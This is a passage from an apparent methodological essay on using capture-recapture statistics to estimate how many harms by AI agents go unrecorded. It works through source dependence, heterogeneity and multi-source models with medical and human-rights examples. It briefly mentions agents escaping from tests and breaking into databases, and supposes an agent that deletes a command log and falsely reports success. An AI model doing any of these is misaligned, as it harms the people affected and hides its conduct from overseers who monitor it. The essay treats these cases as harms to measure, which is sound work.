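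The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unrecorded for about three months. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything, although in one case the agent had got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Without the Hugging Face attack, these harms, like the Medicare break-in, might still be undiscovered.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's records can't serve as two sources for one population, because each company was searching the runs of its own models. The problem arises when an analyst compares developers' records with the press, victims' reports or a public database. After July, developers were searching for agents that had escaped from tests, and reporters had a reason to ask about them. If database editors were also quicker to recognise such cases, all of these sources would have become more likely to record the same kind of harm at the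 same time. The added attention did not make them more likely to record other harms, such as an agent quietly overcharging customers. A large overlap between the sources on escapes from tests would then lower the estimate for agent harms in general.

Victims' own reports provide little independent evidence in this case. Before Anthropic told the organisations about the break-ins, none appeared in both their records and the company's. Afterwards the records would have agreed, but only because Anthropic had informed the victims. The initial lack of overlap does not mean that victims never notice. If each organisation had a 20 per cent chance of spotting a break-in by itself, two organisations would both miss theirs 64 per cent of the time.

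### When one record prevents another

Negative dependence can arise, for example, when a harm found by one source is fixed before the other source reports it. In the earlier example of 1,000 harms, the monitor finds 200 and users would also report 200, including 40 that the monitor found. If the developer restores the lost files or refunds the money in half of those 40 cases before the users complain, and those users then don't report the harm, users report only 180 harms and the overlap falls to 20. The estimate becomes 200 × 180 / 20 = 1,800, almost twice the true number.

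Sources that cover different cases have the same effect. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) mentions groups that collect reports of killings in different regions or periods, or from supporters of rival political parties. For agents, a developer's monitor might cover only the agents on its own servers, while most complaints come from people who run agents on their own computers. Few harms would then appear in both sources, and an analyst who hadn't noticed the division would conclude that a very large number were still undiscovered.

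Both kinds of dependence can occur in one pair of sources. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* compared doctors' notifications with laboratory records for 2003. A laboratory diagnosis may have made notification more likely, which is positive dependence. But the researchers couldn't get the first three and a half months of records from one large hospital, so patients notified from there in that period could be in the laboratory list only if another laboratory had also diagnosed them, which is negative dependence. In the agent example, 20 referrals from the developer would offset the 20 complaints that users didn't make, so the counts would return to 200, 200 and 40 and the estimate would be correct by chance.

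Positive dependence seems to be more common, at least in records of killings. Lum and Ball examined pairs of lists from Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, and estimated that between 68 and 93 per cent of the pairs in each country were positively dependent. An analyst who has good reason to expect positive dependence can treat the two-source estimate as a probable minimum, as Ball and Lum did with the official American figure of 928 police killings a year. Such a minimum is more useful than a count of recorded cases because it includes some of the unrecorded ones. For agent harms, I expect positive dependence between most pairs of sources because they so often get cases from each other, but the case of the refunded users shows that it isn't guaranteed.

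### Why two sources cannot reveal their own dependence

Two sources, A and B, provide three counts: the harms found by both, the harms found only by A, and the harms found only by B. The unknowns are the total number of harms, the capture probability of each source, and the strength of the dependence between the sources. Lum and Ball point out that three counts can't determine four unknowns. An analyst who assumes a value for either the total or the dependence can work out the other.

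If 12 harms appear in both sources, 48 only in the monitor and 28 only in user reports, then for any total above 88, some degree of dependence between the sources would produce exactly these counts. All of these totals fit the data perfectly, so no goodness-of-fit test can choose between them. This is why the odds ratio that Carmona and colleagues calculated could not show that their hepatitis sources were independent.

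More data of the same kind doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by dependence between the sources. If the counts were ten times larger, at 120, 480 and 280, the estimate under independence would be 2,000, and its interval would be narrower relative to the estimate. But the range of totals that different degrees of dependence allow would be proportionally just as wide. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity (2024)* makes the general point that the total can't be identified if the sources are irreparably dependent.

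Information from outside the two sources can help. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* examined how the local records were compiled, found that two official sets depended heavily on each other, and merged them before comparing them with church records. An analyst of agent harms could likewise merge a developer's notices with the regulator's file of those notices, but she would then need a separate second source. A third source would let her estimate the dependence between pairs of sources, but only with a new assumption about all three. She could also make one source independent by choosing agent runs at random for review. Many researchers have only two sources, however. In the French review of infectious disease records, eight of the nine capture-recapture studies matched a hospital database to a single other database.

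### Trying several degrees of dependence

If the dependence is unknown, the analyst can calculate the total for several plausible values and report all of them. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, give a formula for this. It uses odds, which here means the number of harms that source A recorded divided by the number that it missed. They define ξ (the Greek letter xi) as the odds among harms that source B missed, divided by the odds among harms that B recorded. Write n11 for the harms in both sources, n10 for those only in A, n01 for those only in B, and n00 for the unseen harms. Then

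ξ = (n10 / n00) / (n11 / n01)

Solving for the unseen count gives

n00 = n10 × n01 / (ξ × n11)

When ξ = 1, the sources are independent and the formula is the same as the earlier one for the empty cell. The unseen count rises when ξ is below 1, because the dependence is positive, and falls when ξ is above 1, because the dependence is negative.

In the invented example, the unseen count under independence is 112, which the analyst divides by each value of ξ. The last column below is the easiest to judge because it shows what each value implies about the monitor. The monitor caught 30 per cent of the harms that users reported, whatever the value of ξ.

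| ξ | Unseen harms | Total | Share of harms users missed that the monitor recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 144 | 46% |
| 1 | 112 | 200 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 224 | 312 | 18% |
| 0.25 | 448 | 536 | 10% |

To choose a row, the analyst has to estimate how often the monitor finds harms that no user noticed. A rate of 18 or even 10 per cent seems plausible, since damage that is obvious to a user is often obvious to a monitor too. But both rates give totals above 265, the upper end of Chapman's interval for the same counts. In this example, the uncertainty about dependence is larger than the uncertainty from chance, and the usual interval accounts only for chance.

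In the referral example, the monitor recorded 120 of the harms in the register and missed 160, so the odds were 0.75. Among the harms not in the register, it recorded 80 and missed 640, so the odds were 0.125. Dividing the second odds by the first gives a ξ of one sixth. A developer that tells a regulator about half of its cases that are missing from the register therefore produces stronger dependence than any row in the table, and an analyst who stopped at 0.25 would still have underestimated the total.

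Lum and Ball looked for plausible values in other data. The official estimate of American police killings for 2003 to 2009 and 2011 was 7,427, based on 1,681 killings in both databases and 3,643 in only one. Lum and Ball adjusted this estimate using the degrees of dependence they had estimated for the five countries, where three or more lists were available. The total rose to about 10,000, so the two databases would have missed about 47 per cent of killings instead of 28 per cent. By the formula above, that corresponds to a ξ of roughly 0.4.

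Their approach works only if the American databases depend on each other about as much as the lists from those countries do. The results were similar whichever country they used, which is encouraging, but police reporting in the United States could still differ from all five. The estimates for those countries also rest on their own assumptions. There seems to be no comparable collection of studies for agent harms, so an analyst would have to defend her range of ξ by describing how harms come to be recorded in each source. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues argue that researchers should not publish an estimate if no assumption about the unseen cases can be justified.

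### Miscarriages after vaccination in Taiwan

A drug safety study shows what happens when researchers skip this step. Side effects, like agent harms, often reach the authorities only if somebody links the damage to a possible cause and reports it. *Adverse Events Following Pandemic A (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Pregnant Women* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) estimated the number of miscarriages among 14,474 pregnant women in Taiwan vaccinated against pandemic influenza. The estimate covered miscarriages after vaccination, whether or not the vaccine had caused them.

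Their first source, a national reporting system open to patients, doctors and manufacturers, had 16 miscarriages. The second, a database linking vaccination records to diagnoses in health insurance records, had 135. The researchers matched cases by a personal identifier and by the dates of vaccination and diagnosis, allowing a difference of up to seven days, and found six cases in both sources. Chapman's formula gives 17 × 136 / 7 − 1, or 329, with an interval from 196 to 553. By this estimate, the reporting system had received about 5 per cent of the miscarriages.

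Huang and colleagues don't argue that the sources were independent, but they acknowledge that some cases were more likely than others to enter a source. Miscarriages long after vaccination were less likely to be reported, and women vaccinated in a doctor's office were more likely to be in the insurance-linked database than those vaccinated at a school or workplace, whose paper records had to be typed in by staff. They don't discuss whether a case in one source was more likely to be in the other.

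The insurance records and the reports were probably positively dependent. A woman who miscarried early and never saw a doctor would have no diagnosis in the insurance records and no doctor to suggest making a report. A doctor who treated a miscarriage and suspected the vaccine might both record the diagnosis and send in a report. Both patterns would make the estimate too low. I can't see an equally strong reason for negative dependence, although the study doesn't rule it out.

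Ten cases were only in the reporting system, 129 were only in the insurance-linked database, and six were in both. If the sources are independent, the estimated number of unseen cases is 10 × 129 / 6 = 215, for a total of 360 before Chapman's correction. Under the sensitivity formula, a ξ of 0.5 would raise the total to 575, and a ξ of 0.25 would raise it to 1,005.

The researchers compared their estimate, 2.3 miscarriages per 100 pregnancies, with a normal rate in Taiwan of 12.8, and called the findings reassuring. The three totals above correspond to rates of 2.5, 4.0 and 6.9, all well below 12.8. For dependence alone to raise the estimate to the normal rate, ξ would have to be about 0.13, which is stronger dependence than in the referral example.

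But a rate less than a fifth of normal is suspicious, since nobody expects an influenza vaccine to prevent four in five miscarriages. Huang and colleagues suggest that healthier women chose to be vaccinated, that vaccination may have prevented miscarriages caused by influenza, and that many women were vaccinated after the early weeks, when most miscarriages happen. Missed cases could also explain the low rate. The comparison would be weak even with a perfect count, because the researchers didn't know how many women were vaccinated at each stage of pregnancy.

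The separate result for one of the two vaccines is more misleading. Among the 1,275 women who received it, the reporting system had one miscarriage, which was also among the 25 in the insurance-linked database. The formula gives a total of 25, with an interval from 25 to 25. The estimated unseen count is zero for any value of ξ, because no case was only in the reporting system. This apparent certainty comes from a single report. If that report had concerned a woman who was not in the database, Chapman's formula would have given 51.

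## When some harms are easier to find than others

Two sources can overlap too much even if neither passes cases to the other, because both are likely to include the harms that are easiest to find. If an agent wipes a company's database, the developer's monitor will probably raise an alarm and the customer will probably complain, but both may miss an agent that rounds invoices up by a few cents.

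Equal catchability, the condition that a given source is equally likely to record every harm, fails when some harms are easier to find than others. Statisticians call this heterogeneity. An analyst can deal with referrals by finding out who told whom, but to deal with heterogeneity, she has to know which harms were easy to find.

Public records of AI incidents probably capture some harms more readily than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that incident databases rely on the media and so overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) says that companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in its catalogue of public reports about agents, and that a single research site supplies the largest block of records. A harm at a small firm that no English-language reporter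 follows could have a low capture probability in several databases at once.

### The bias from unequal chances

Let a be the chance that source A records a particular harm and b the chance that source B records it. Both vary from harm to harm. Suppose that the sources do not influence each other, so the chance that both record this harm is a × b. Write ā and b̄ for the averages over all N harms. On average, source A holds N × ā harms and source B holds N × b̄. The overlap is N times the average of a × b, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

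average of a × b = ā × b̄ + cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if harms with a high chance in one source tend to have a high chance in the other, and negative if they tend to have a low one. The Lincoln-Petersen formula then gives about

N / (1 + cov(a, b) / (ā × b̄))

This is the earlier formula for dependent sources, rewritten to show what causes the dependence. A positive covariance makes the estimate too low, and a negative one makes it too high.

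If source B has the same chance of recording every harm, b is constant and the covariance is zero, however uneven source A is. The unevenness of A then adds no bias to the estimate, provided that the sources do not influence each other. An analyst can therefore use a badly skewed monitor as it is if she can compare it with one source that is equally likely to record every harm.

### Conspicuous and quiet harms

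Suppose that agents cause 1,000 harms in a year. Of these, 200 are conspicuous, and each source finds any one of them with probability 0.8. The other 800 are quiet, and each source finds any one of them with probability 0.05. The average counts are as follows.

| | True number | In source A | In source B | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 200 | 160 | 160 | 128 | 192 |
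| Quiet | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 | 78 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 130 | 270 |

An analyst who ignores the difference in how easy harms are to find estimates a total of 200 × 200 / 130, or 308. She concludes that the sources have missed 38 harms, but they have missed 730. The average chance of finding a harm is 0.2 in each source and the covariance is 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09, so the bias formula gives 1,000 / (1 + 0.09/0.04), which is also 308. Chapman's interval runs from 289 to 326, which excludes the true total of 1,000.

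Heterogeneity distorts the estimate much more here than the developer's referrals to a register did in the earlier example, where the estimate was 467 and ξ was one sixth. Here ξ is about one twentieth, even though the sources never communicate. An analyst who based her range of ξ only on how often the sources exchange cases would set its lower end much too high.

Replacing source B with one that finds every harm with probability 0.2 would correct the estimate. The new source would still record 200 harms, but 40 would be conspicuous and 160 quiet. Its overlap with source A would be 160 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.2 = 40, and the estimate would be 1,000.

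Without such a source, the analyst can split the harms into the two groups and estimate each separately. The conspicuous group gives 160 × 160 / 128 = 200 and the quiet group gives 40 × 40 / 2 = 800, which add up to the correct total of 1,000. But the 800 depends on only two matches. One match would have given 1,600, and three would have given 533. With an average overlap of 2, there would be no match at all in about one year in seven, and the formula would give no answer. Chapman's formula gives 559 for the quiet group, with an interval from 50 to 1,068. The lower end of that interval is impossible, because the two sources have already recorded 78 quiet harms. Splitting the harms therefore corrects the estimate but loses its precision, leaving it too uncertain to use.

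### A safeguard that seems to do harm

Now suppose the developer installs a safeguard that blocks all 200 conspicuous harms and none of the quiet ones. The true total falls from 1,000 to 800. Each source records 40 harms, the overlap is 2, and the estimate is 800. Anyone comparing the two years would see the estimate rise from 308 to 800 and might conclude that the safeguard had more than doubled the number of harms.

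The second-year estimate is better because the remaining harms are equally easy to find. The first-year estimate was wrong because conspicuous harms made up the overlap between searches. A partial safeguard produces a different pattern.

| Conspicuous harms blocked | True total | In each source | Overlap | In at least one | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 130 | 270 | 308 |
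| 100 | 900 | 120 | 66 | 174 | 218 |
| 180 | 820 | 56 | 14.8 | 97 | 212 |
| 200 | 800 | 40 | 2 | 78 | 800 |

Blocking half of the conspicuous harms lowers the true total by 10 per cent and the estimate by 29 per cent. Blocking the last 20 of them makes the estimate almost four times as large. The recorded count falls whenever the true total does, but over the whole table it falls by 71 per cent and the true total by only 20 per cent, so it greatly overstates the safeguard's effect.

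A better monitor can also raise the estimate. If the developer improves source A so that it finds quiet harms with probability 0.2 instead of 0.05, source A records 320 harms and the overlap is 136. The estimate rises from 308 to 471, although the actual number of harms has not changed. To compare two years reliably, the analyst would have to compare quiet harms separately, but too few of them appear in both sources to reveal any but the largest changes.

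### Sources that specialise

If each source is good at finding what the other misses, the covariance is negative. Suppose there are 500 harms of one type, such as deleted files, and 500 of another, such as messages sent to the wrong people. The monitor finds deletions with probability 0.6 and misdirected messages with probability 0.1. For user reports, the probabilities are reversed. Each source records 300 + 50 = 350 harms. The overlap is 500 × 0.06 = 30 for each type, or 60 in all. The estimate is therefore 350 × 350 / 60, or about 2,042, which is about twice the true number.

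*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021) gives a more extreme case with two equally populous regions. List 1 includes each person in region A with a 90 per cent chance and each person in region B with a 10 per cent chance, and list 2 has the reverse. Each list contains half of all the people, but only 18 per cent of the people on list 2 are also on list 1. If there were 1,000 people, the simple formula would estimate the population at 2,778. The software paper *drpop* (Das and Kennedy, 2021) describes two hospitals whose patients mostly go to the nearer one. The two patient lists may be independent within any neighbourhood, but they are not independent over the whole city.

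Sources that specialise in different types of harm are easier to correct for than sources that both favour conspicuous cases. The monitor records 300 deletions and users report 50, with 30 in both, so the estimate for deletions is 500. The same calculation works for the messages. Each estimate rests on 30 matches because one source finds that type of harm well, but neither source finds quiet harms well.

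### Bugs that agents and maintainers find

Software offers some evidence about how differently people and AI systems search. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 open-source code repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that were already there and that the people maintaining the code fixed in the next 18 months. They then had coding agents based on ten language models search the old code. The best run found 20.8 per cent of these bugs. At most 8.1 per cent of the agent's findings in any run matched one of them.

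Most of the other findings were real bugs too. A panel of language models tried to demonstrate each bug in a sample and confirmed 84 per cent of those that the maintainers had not fixed. One of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with it on 93 per cent of the cases that neither left undecided. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5 per cent of the agents' findings and 9.9 per cent of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle some supported kind of input made up 7.7 per cent of the findings and 18.0 per cent of the fixes. The researchers suggest that people notice failures when they run the software, while agents find logical errors by reading the code.

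The agents agreed with each other far more than with the maintainers. When none of nine runs by GPT-5.6 Luna found a maintainers' bug, other models found it 5 per cent of the time, but when all nine runs found it, other models found it 87 per cent of the time. So even monitors built on different language models may well miss the same harms.

The Luna runs also show that the simple formula can give far too low an estimate. A run produced 2,636 distinct findings on average, and 57 per cent of them also appeared in any other given run. Treating two runs as two sources gives 2,636 / 0.57, or about 4,600 findings in all, whether correct or not. But ten runs together produced 7,472 distinct findings. The researchers also fitted a model to all ten runs that assumed equal catchability, meaning that every finding had the same chance of appearing in a run. It implied a total of 7,577, only 105 more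 than the runs had already found, although the last five runs had added almost 1,800. The model was clearly inconsistent with the data.

Comparing one Luna run with the maintainers gives a total nearly eight times as large. The run found 7.6 per cent of the maintainers' bugs, and dividing its 2,636 findings by 0.076 gives about 34,700, or 31,000 after removing the 11 per cent of findings that the panel judged false. This estimate is too high if the maintainers and the agents tend to find different kinds of bugs. But some bugs seem to be easier for everyone to find, which would make the estimate too low. Of the findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs, 10.5 per cent matched maintainers' bugs, compared with 7.0 per cent of a single run's findings. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

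Paina and colleagues made their own estimate of the total without capture-recapture, by fitting three standard curves to the pace at which maintainers fixed the old bugs and extending the curves into the future. The curves predicted that between 7,200 and 9,400 bugs would be fixed within ten years, and that 13,030, 15,089 or 747,859 would be fixed eventually. When fitted to the first half of the period, the curves predicted the number of later fixes to within 12, 9 and 4 per cent, and the most accurate was the one that gives 747,859. The researchers conclude that the data do not put a finite upper limit on the number of bugs.

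### Harms that no source can find

A harm with zero capture probability in every source adds nothing to the sources' counts or their overlap. Suppose the example of conspicuous and quiet harms also contained 300 harms that neither the monitor nor the users could ever notice. The counts would still be 200, 200 and 130, and the estimate would still be 308. Estimating the conspicuous and quiet harms separately would still give 1,000, but the true total would be 1,300. The counts would be the same with 3,000 such harms or with none, so no calculation from the counts can show how many there are.

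An agent might create harms of this kind by deleting the log of a command and telling the user that the task had gone well, which would hide the damage from both the monitor and the user. Concealment that sometimes fails is nearly as bad for the estimate, because it lowers a harm's chance of being found by each source, which makes the covariance between those chances more positive. A harm that is invisible to only one source is less of a problem. Suppose the monitor can never see 300 of 1,000 harms and finds 30 per cent of the other 700, while a second source finds 20 per cent of everything. The monitor finds 210 harms, the second source finds 200, and both find 42 of the same harms, so the estimate is 210 × 200 / 42 = 1,000, the true total.

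Harms with a tiny but positive chance of being recorded are hard to estimate for a different reason. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) starts from p, the chance that a case appears in at least one source. Each recorded case stands for 1/p cases. In the example, p is 0.96 for a conspicuous harm and 0.0975 for a quiet one, and 192 / 0.96 + 78 / 0.0975 is again 1,000. But a case with p = 0.001 would stand for 1,000 cases, so the total would depend on whether such a case happened to be recorded. If an analyst knew p for every recorded case, the mean squared error of the total would be N times the average of 1/p over all N harms, minus N. In the example, this implies a typical error of about 86 harms. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean squared error would be infinite.

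In practice, she has to estimate p as well, and the records contain few of the low-p cases that matter most. Johndrow and colleagues cite earlier work by Link, who showed that simple models could fit the recorded cases almost equally well and still give very different numbers of unseen ones, as the three curves did in PROBE. They propose estimating only the observable population, the cases whose p is above some threshold. This smaller claim is easier to defend, but the estimate depends heavily on the threshold. In the example, the observable population is 1,000 harms with a threshold of 0.05 but only 200 with a threshold of 0.1, because the quiet harms have a p just below 0.1.

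### Splitting the harms into groups

The oldest remedy is stratification, which means splitting the cases into groups. It works if, within each group, at least one source is equally likely to record every harm. Carmona and colleagues, for example, split the Catalan hepatitis cases by age.

The analyst needs to know which groups to estimate separately. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* compared its two sources by the sex and age of the dead and by the season, place and region of death, and made separate estimates where the sources differed significantly. This check detects specialisation but doesn't detect a preference for conspicuous cases that both sources share. In the example of conspicuous and quiet harms, each source contains 160 conspicuous harms and 40 quiet ones, so the sources look identical, but the estimate is less than a third of the true total. A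 better check compares the share of source B's harms that source A also contains, which is 80 per cent for conspicuous harms and 5 per cent for quiet ones.

The groups must also be nearly pure. No database records how conspicuous a harm is, so an analyst would have to sort harms by something like the type of damage or the size of the victim. Suppose her first group contains 160 conspicuous harms and 80 quiet ones, and her second contains 40 conspicuous harms and 720 quiet ones. She has put 88 per cent of the 1,000 harms in the right group. Each group then gives an estimate of about 170, and the total is 339, against 308 without any split. The 40 misplaced harms account for almost all the overlap in the second group, so the formula gives an estimate as if most of the 720 quiet harms had been found. Because the split barely changes the estimate, she could easily conclude that heterogeneity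 was not a problem.

### Using more detail about each harm

Covariate methods extend stratification to many characteristics at once, including continuous ones such as the size of a loss, by modelling how the chance of being recorded varies with them. Das, Kennedy and Jewell assume that two sources are independent among cases with the same recorded characteristics, x. From the recorded cases, they estimate three shares for each x: the share that is in source A, q1(x), the share in source B, q2(x), and the share in both, q12(x). The chance that at least one of the two sources recorded a case with these characteristics is then

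γ(x) = q12(x) / (q1(x) × q2(x))

and each recorded case stands for 1/γ(x) cases. For the quiet harms, this is (2/78) / (40/78)², or 0.0975, so with a single yes-or-no characteristic the method gives the same answer as splitting.

With many characteristics, the analyst has to estimate the three shares by regression or machine learning, and errors in them carry over into the total. Das and colleagues propose a "doubly robust" estimator, whose error depends on products of the errors in the separate estimates. The total can therefore be accurate when some of the shares are wrong, provided the others are good. In simulations with a population of 5,000, this estimator tolerated much rougher estimates of the shares than the simple version did. The advantage was less clear when the sources had recorded well under half the population.

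The researchers applied the method to killings and disappearances in Peru between 1980 and 2000. The truth commission mostly listed people who had been killed, while the public defender and human rights groups mostly listed people who had disappeared. Using the age, sex and location of the 24,692 recorded victims, the researchers estimated a total of 68,874, with an interval from 58,543 to 79,204. One earlier estimate was close to 69,000, but another, which left out many areas, was about 48,000.

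The robustness covers mistakes in estimating the shares but not characteristics that nobody recorded. If conspicuous and quiet harms look the same in the records, the method will give about 308 however good the machine learning is. It also needs some chance of overlap for every set of characteristics, and low capture probabilities are a problem for this whole family of methods. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (2011) notes the same weakness in the widely used Huggins-Alho estimator, which also adds up 1/p over the recorded cases. Peru had almost 25,000 recorded victims, while an analyst with 88 agent harms and 12 matches could perhaps split the records only once.

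### Chao's lower bound

In 1987 the statistician Anne Chao published a method that needs no information about individual cases. Let f1 be the number of harms that exactly one source recorded and f2 the number that exactly two recorded. The unseen count is then at least about

f1² / (2 × f2)

Suppose there are two sources, and each harm has its own capture probability p, which is the same in both. On average, the unseen count f0 is the sum of (1 − p)² over all harms, f1 is twice the sum of p × (1 − p), and f2 is the sum of p². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of products can't exceed the product of the two sums of squares. So (f1 / 2)² is at most f0 × f2, and f0 is at least f1² / (4 × f2), which is half of the usual expression. For k sources, the bound is (k − 1) / k times the usual expression, and this factor approaches one as k grows.

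With two sources, the bound does little to improve the estimate for the conspicuous and quiet harms. Exactly one source found 140 harms (f1) and both found 130 (f2), so the unseen count is at least 38. The bound is correct, since the true count is 730, but the simple formula also gave 38.

Ten sources with the same chances of finding each harm as before record nearly all the conspicuous harms many times, so these harms count toward neither f1 nor f2. About 252 quiet harms appear once and 60 appear twice. The bound with the factor of 9/10 is 479, which is the true unseen count. If there are also 300 harder harms that each source finds with probability 0.005, the true unseen count rises to 764 and the bound to 532. The bound is now below the true count, as a lower bound should be, but it reflects some of what is missing.

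The bound fails if a harm's chance of being found differs between sources. The two specialised sources find 580 harms that only one of them catches (f1) and 60 that both catch (f2), which gives a lower bound of 1,402 unseen harms when there are only 360. The bound also fails when one source finds far more harms than the other. If two independent sources find 90 and 5 per cent of 1,000 equally catchable harms, they miss 95, but the bound is about 4,100.

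*Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* reports both Chapman's estimate and Chao's lower bound. For hepatitis A, laboratories had 560 cases and doctors had notified 587. Chapman's estimate was 1,852 and Chao's bound was 1,858. For hepatitis C, laboratories had 1,757 cases and doctors had notified 89, with 75 in both sources. Chapman's estimate was 2,081, but Chao's bound was 11,359. The researchers suggest that Chao's figure may be more realistic where positive dependence between the sources has made Chapman's too low. But two independent sources this unequal in size would also produce such a gap, so the 11,359 is not evidence that thousands more people were infected.

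## Three or more sources, and the assumption the data cannot check

With only two sources, an analyst has to guess how strongly they depend on each other. With a third, she can estimate that dependence, but only among the harms the third source recorded.

In the earlier example, a developer's monitor referred harms to a public register, and the two-source formula estimated 467 harms when there were 1,000. Suppose users also complain about a quarter of all the harms, regardless of whether the monitor or the register has them. The analyst can then split the two-by-two table by whether users complained.

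| | Users complained | Users did not complain |
|---|---|---|
| In the monitor and the register | 30 | 90 |
| In the monitor only | 20 | 60 |
| In the register only | 40 | 120 |
| In neither | 160 | ? |

The left column has no empty cell, because users complained about 160 harms that the monitor and the register both missed. The analyst can therefore calculate the odds ratio between the monitor and the register for the harms that users complained about. It is 30 × 160 / (20 × 40) = 6, and it would be 1 if the two sources were independent. If the odds ratio is also 6 among the harms that users did not complain about, the missing number is 6 × 60 × 120 / 90 = 480. Adding the 520 recorded harms gives 1,000, the true total.

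She can't check whether the odds ratio is the same in both columns, because the seven recorded counts would be identical whatever the ratio in the right-hand column. If that ratio were 3, the total would be 760, and if it were 12, the total would be 1,480.

### Log-linear models

A log-linear model turns this calculation into an equation that works for any number of sources. Let a be 1 if the monitor recorded a harm and 0 if it did not, and let b and c do the same for the register and for user complaints. The model writes the logarithm of m, the expected number of harms with a given pattern, as a sum of terms:

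log m(a, b, c) = u + uA × a + uB × b + uC × c + uAB × ab + uAC × ac + uBC × bc + uABC × abc

For a harm in no source, a, b and c are all zero, so only u remains and the expected unseen count is e to the power u. The terms uA, uB and uC depend on how many harms each source finds. The pair term uAB is the logarithm of the odds ratio between the monitor and the register among harms that users missed. The last term, uABC, is how much that logarithm differs among harms that users noticed.

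The equation has eight unknown terms, but the records supply only seven counts. The usual solution is to set uABC to zero, which statisticians call the assumption of no highest-order interaction. Solving for the unseen count then gives

m(0,0,0) = m(1,1,1) × m(1,0,0) × m(0,1,0) × m(0,0,1) / [m(1,1,0) × m(1,0,1) × m(0,1,1)]

In the example, this is 30 × 60 × 120 × 160 / (90 × 20 × 40) = 480. The analyst assumes that any two sources are as strongly linked among the harms the remaining source recorded as among those it missed. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in Gaza, still describes this assumption as standard.

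The analyst can also drop some or all of the pair terms. With three sources, there are eight possible models, from one with all three pair terms to one with none, in which the sources are independent. Dropping a pair term makes the estimate less variable. It is also a testable assumption, because the model then has fewer terms than counts and may fit the counts badly. Analysts often choose among the models with a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra terms.

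Amiri, Mohammadi and colleagues (2021), in *Capture-recapture based study on the completeness of smear positive pulmonary tuberculosis reporting*, used this procedure in the Iranian city of Ahvaz. Laboratories had recorded 121 cases, hospitals 46 and doctors 25, and together they had recorded 134 different patients. The model with all three pair terms gave a total of 135, but the software issued a warning for it. The other seven gave 139 to 155. The researchers chose the model with no pair terms, which had the best score and gave a total of 153, with an interval from 142 to 164.

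The totals are close, probably because laboratories had found most of the cases. But all eight models set the three-way term to zero, so their agreement can't show that it is zero.

### When another source makes the estimate worse

The three-way term is generally not zero when some harms are easier to find than others. In the earlier example, each source finds each of 200 conspicuous harms with probability 0.8 and each of 800 quiet ones with probability 0.05. With three such sources, on average all three find 102.5 harms, each pair alone finds 27.5, and each source alone finds 42.5. The formula gives 102.5 × 42.5³ / 27.5³, or 378 unseen harms, when the true number is 688. The estimated total is 691, which is much better than the 308 estimated from two sources but still well below the true total of 1,000.

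With a fourth source of the same kind, the estimate is about 32,100. The formula for four sources multiplies together the eight counts of harms found in exactly one or three sources, then divides by the product of the seven counts of harms found in exactly two or all four. Few harms here are in exactly two sources, because most conspicuous harms are in three or four and most quiet ones are in one or none. Six of the seven counts in the denominator are therefore small, which makes the estimate very large.

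Binette and Steorts (2021) proved in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that when the analyst wrongly sets the highest-order interaction term to zero, the estimated unseen count is off by a factor that depends only on that term. If every source has the same chance of finding a given harm, but that chance varies from harm to harm, estimates of the total from two sources are always too low, while estimates from three or more can be too low or too high.

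They also worked through a case in which the chances vary smoothly and three quarters of the population is unseen. Even moderate variation cut the estimate to about half the true total. Going from two sources to three reduced the error substantially, but adding a fourth, fifth or sixth made little difference.

A third source also fails if it gets all its cases from the others. Suppose newspapers replace the users in the referral example and report a quarter of the harms in the monitor or the register, but never find a harm themselves. The count of harms found only in newspapers is then zero, and because the formula multiplies by that count, it estimates zero unseen harms and a total of 360, the number already recorded.

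### Latent class models

A latent class model deals with unequal chances directly. The analyst assumes that the harms fall into a few groups, or classes, and that the sources are independent within each class. No record has to show which class a harm belongs to. With two classes and three sources, the expected number of harms in all three sources is

N1 × p1 × p2 × p3 + N2 × q1 × q2 × q3

where N1 and N2 are the sizes of the classes, and the p's and q's are the chances that each source finds a harm in the first or second class. There is a similar expression for every other pattern. The software looks for sizes and chances that reproduce the recorded counts, and then adds up the harms that both classes would leave unrecorded.

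Several solutions may reproduce the counts equally well. The two-class model for three sources has eight unknowns, the sizes of the two classes and six detection chances, but there are only seven counts to estimate them from. Each row of the next table is a solution that produces exactly the counts in the conspicuous and quiet example.

| Conspicuous harms | Chance of finding each | Quiet harms | Chance of finding each | Total |
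|---|---|---|---|---|
| 163 | 0.85 | 308 | 0.20 | 471 |
| 189 | 0.81 | 459 | 0.10 | 648 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 800 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 206 | 0.79 | 1,848 | 0.02 | 2,054 |

Even an analyst who knew there were exactly two classes couldn't tell which row was true. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues proved that the counts determine a single total only if there are at least twice as many sources as classes, so two classes need at least four sources and three need at least six.

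Even with enough sources, the data may not give a usable answer. With a fourth source, the table's last two rows no longer give identical counts, but the numbers of harms found by exactly one, two, three or four sources each differ by at most about four between the rows. Those differences are within chance variation, although one row's total is twice the other's.

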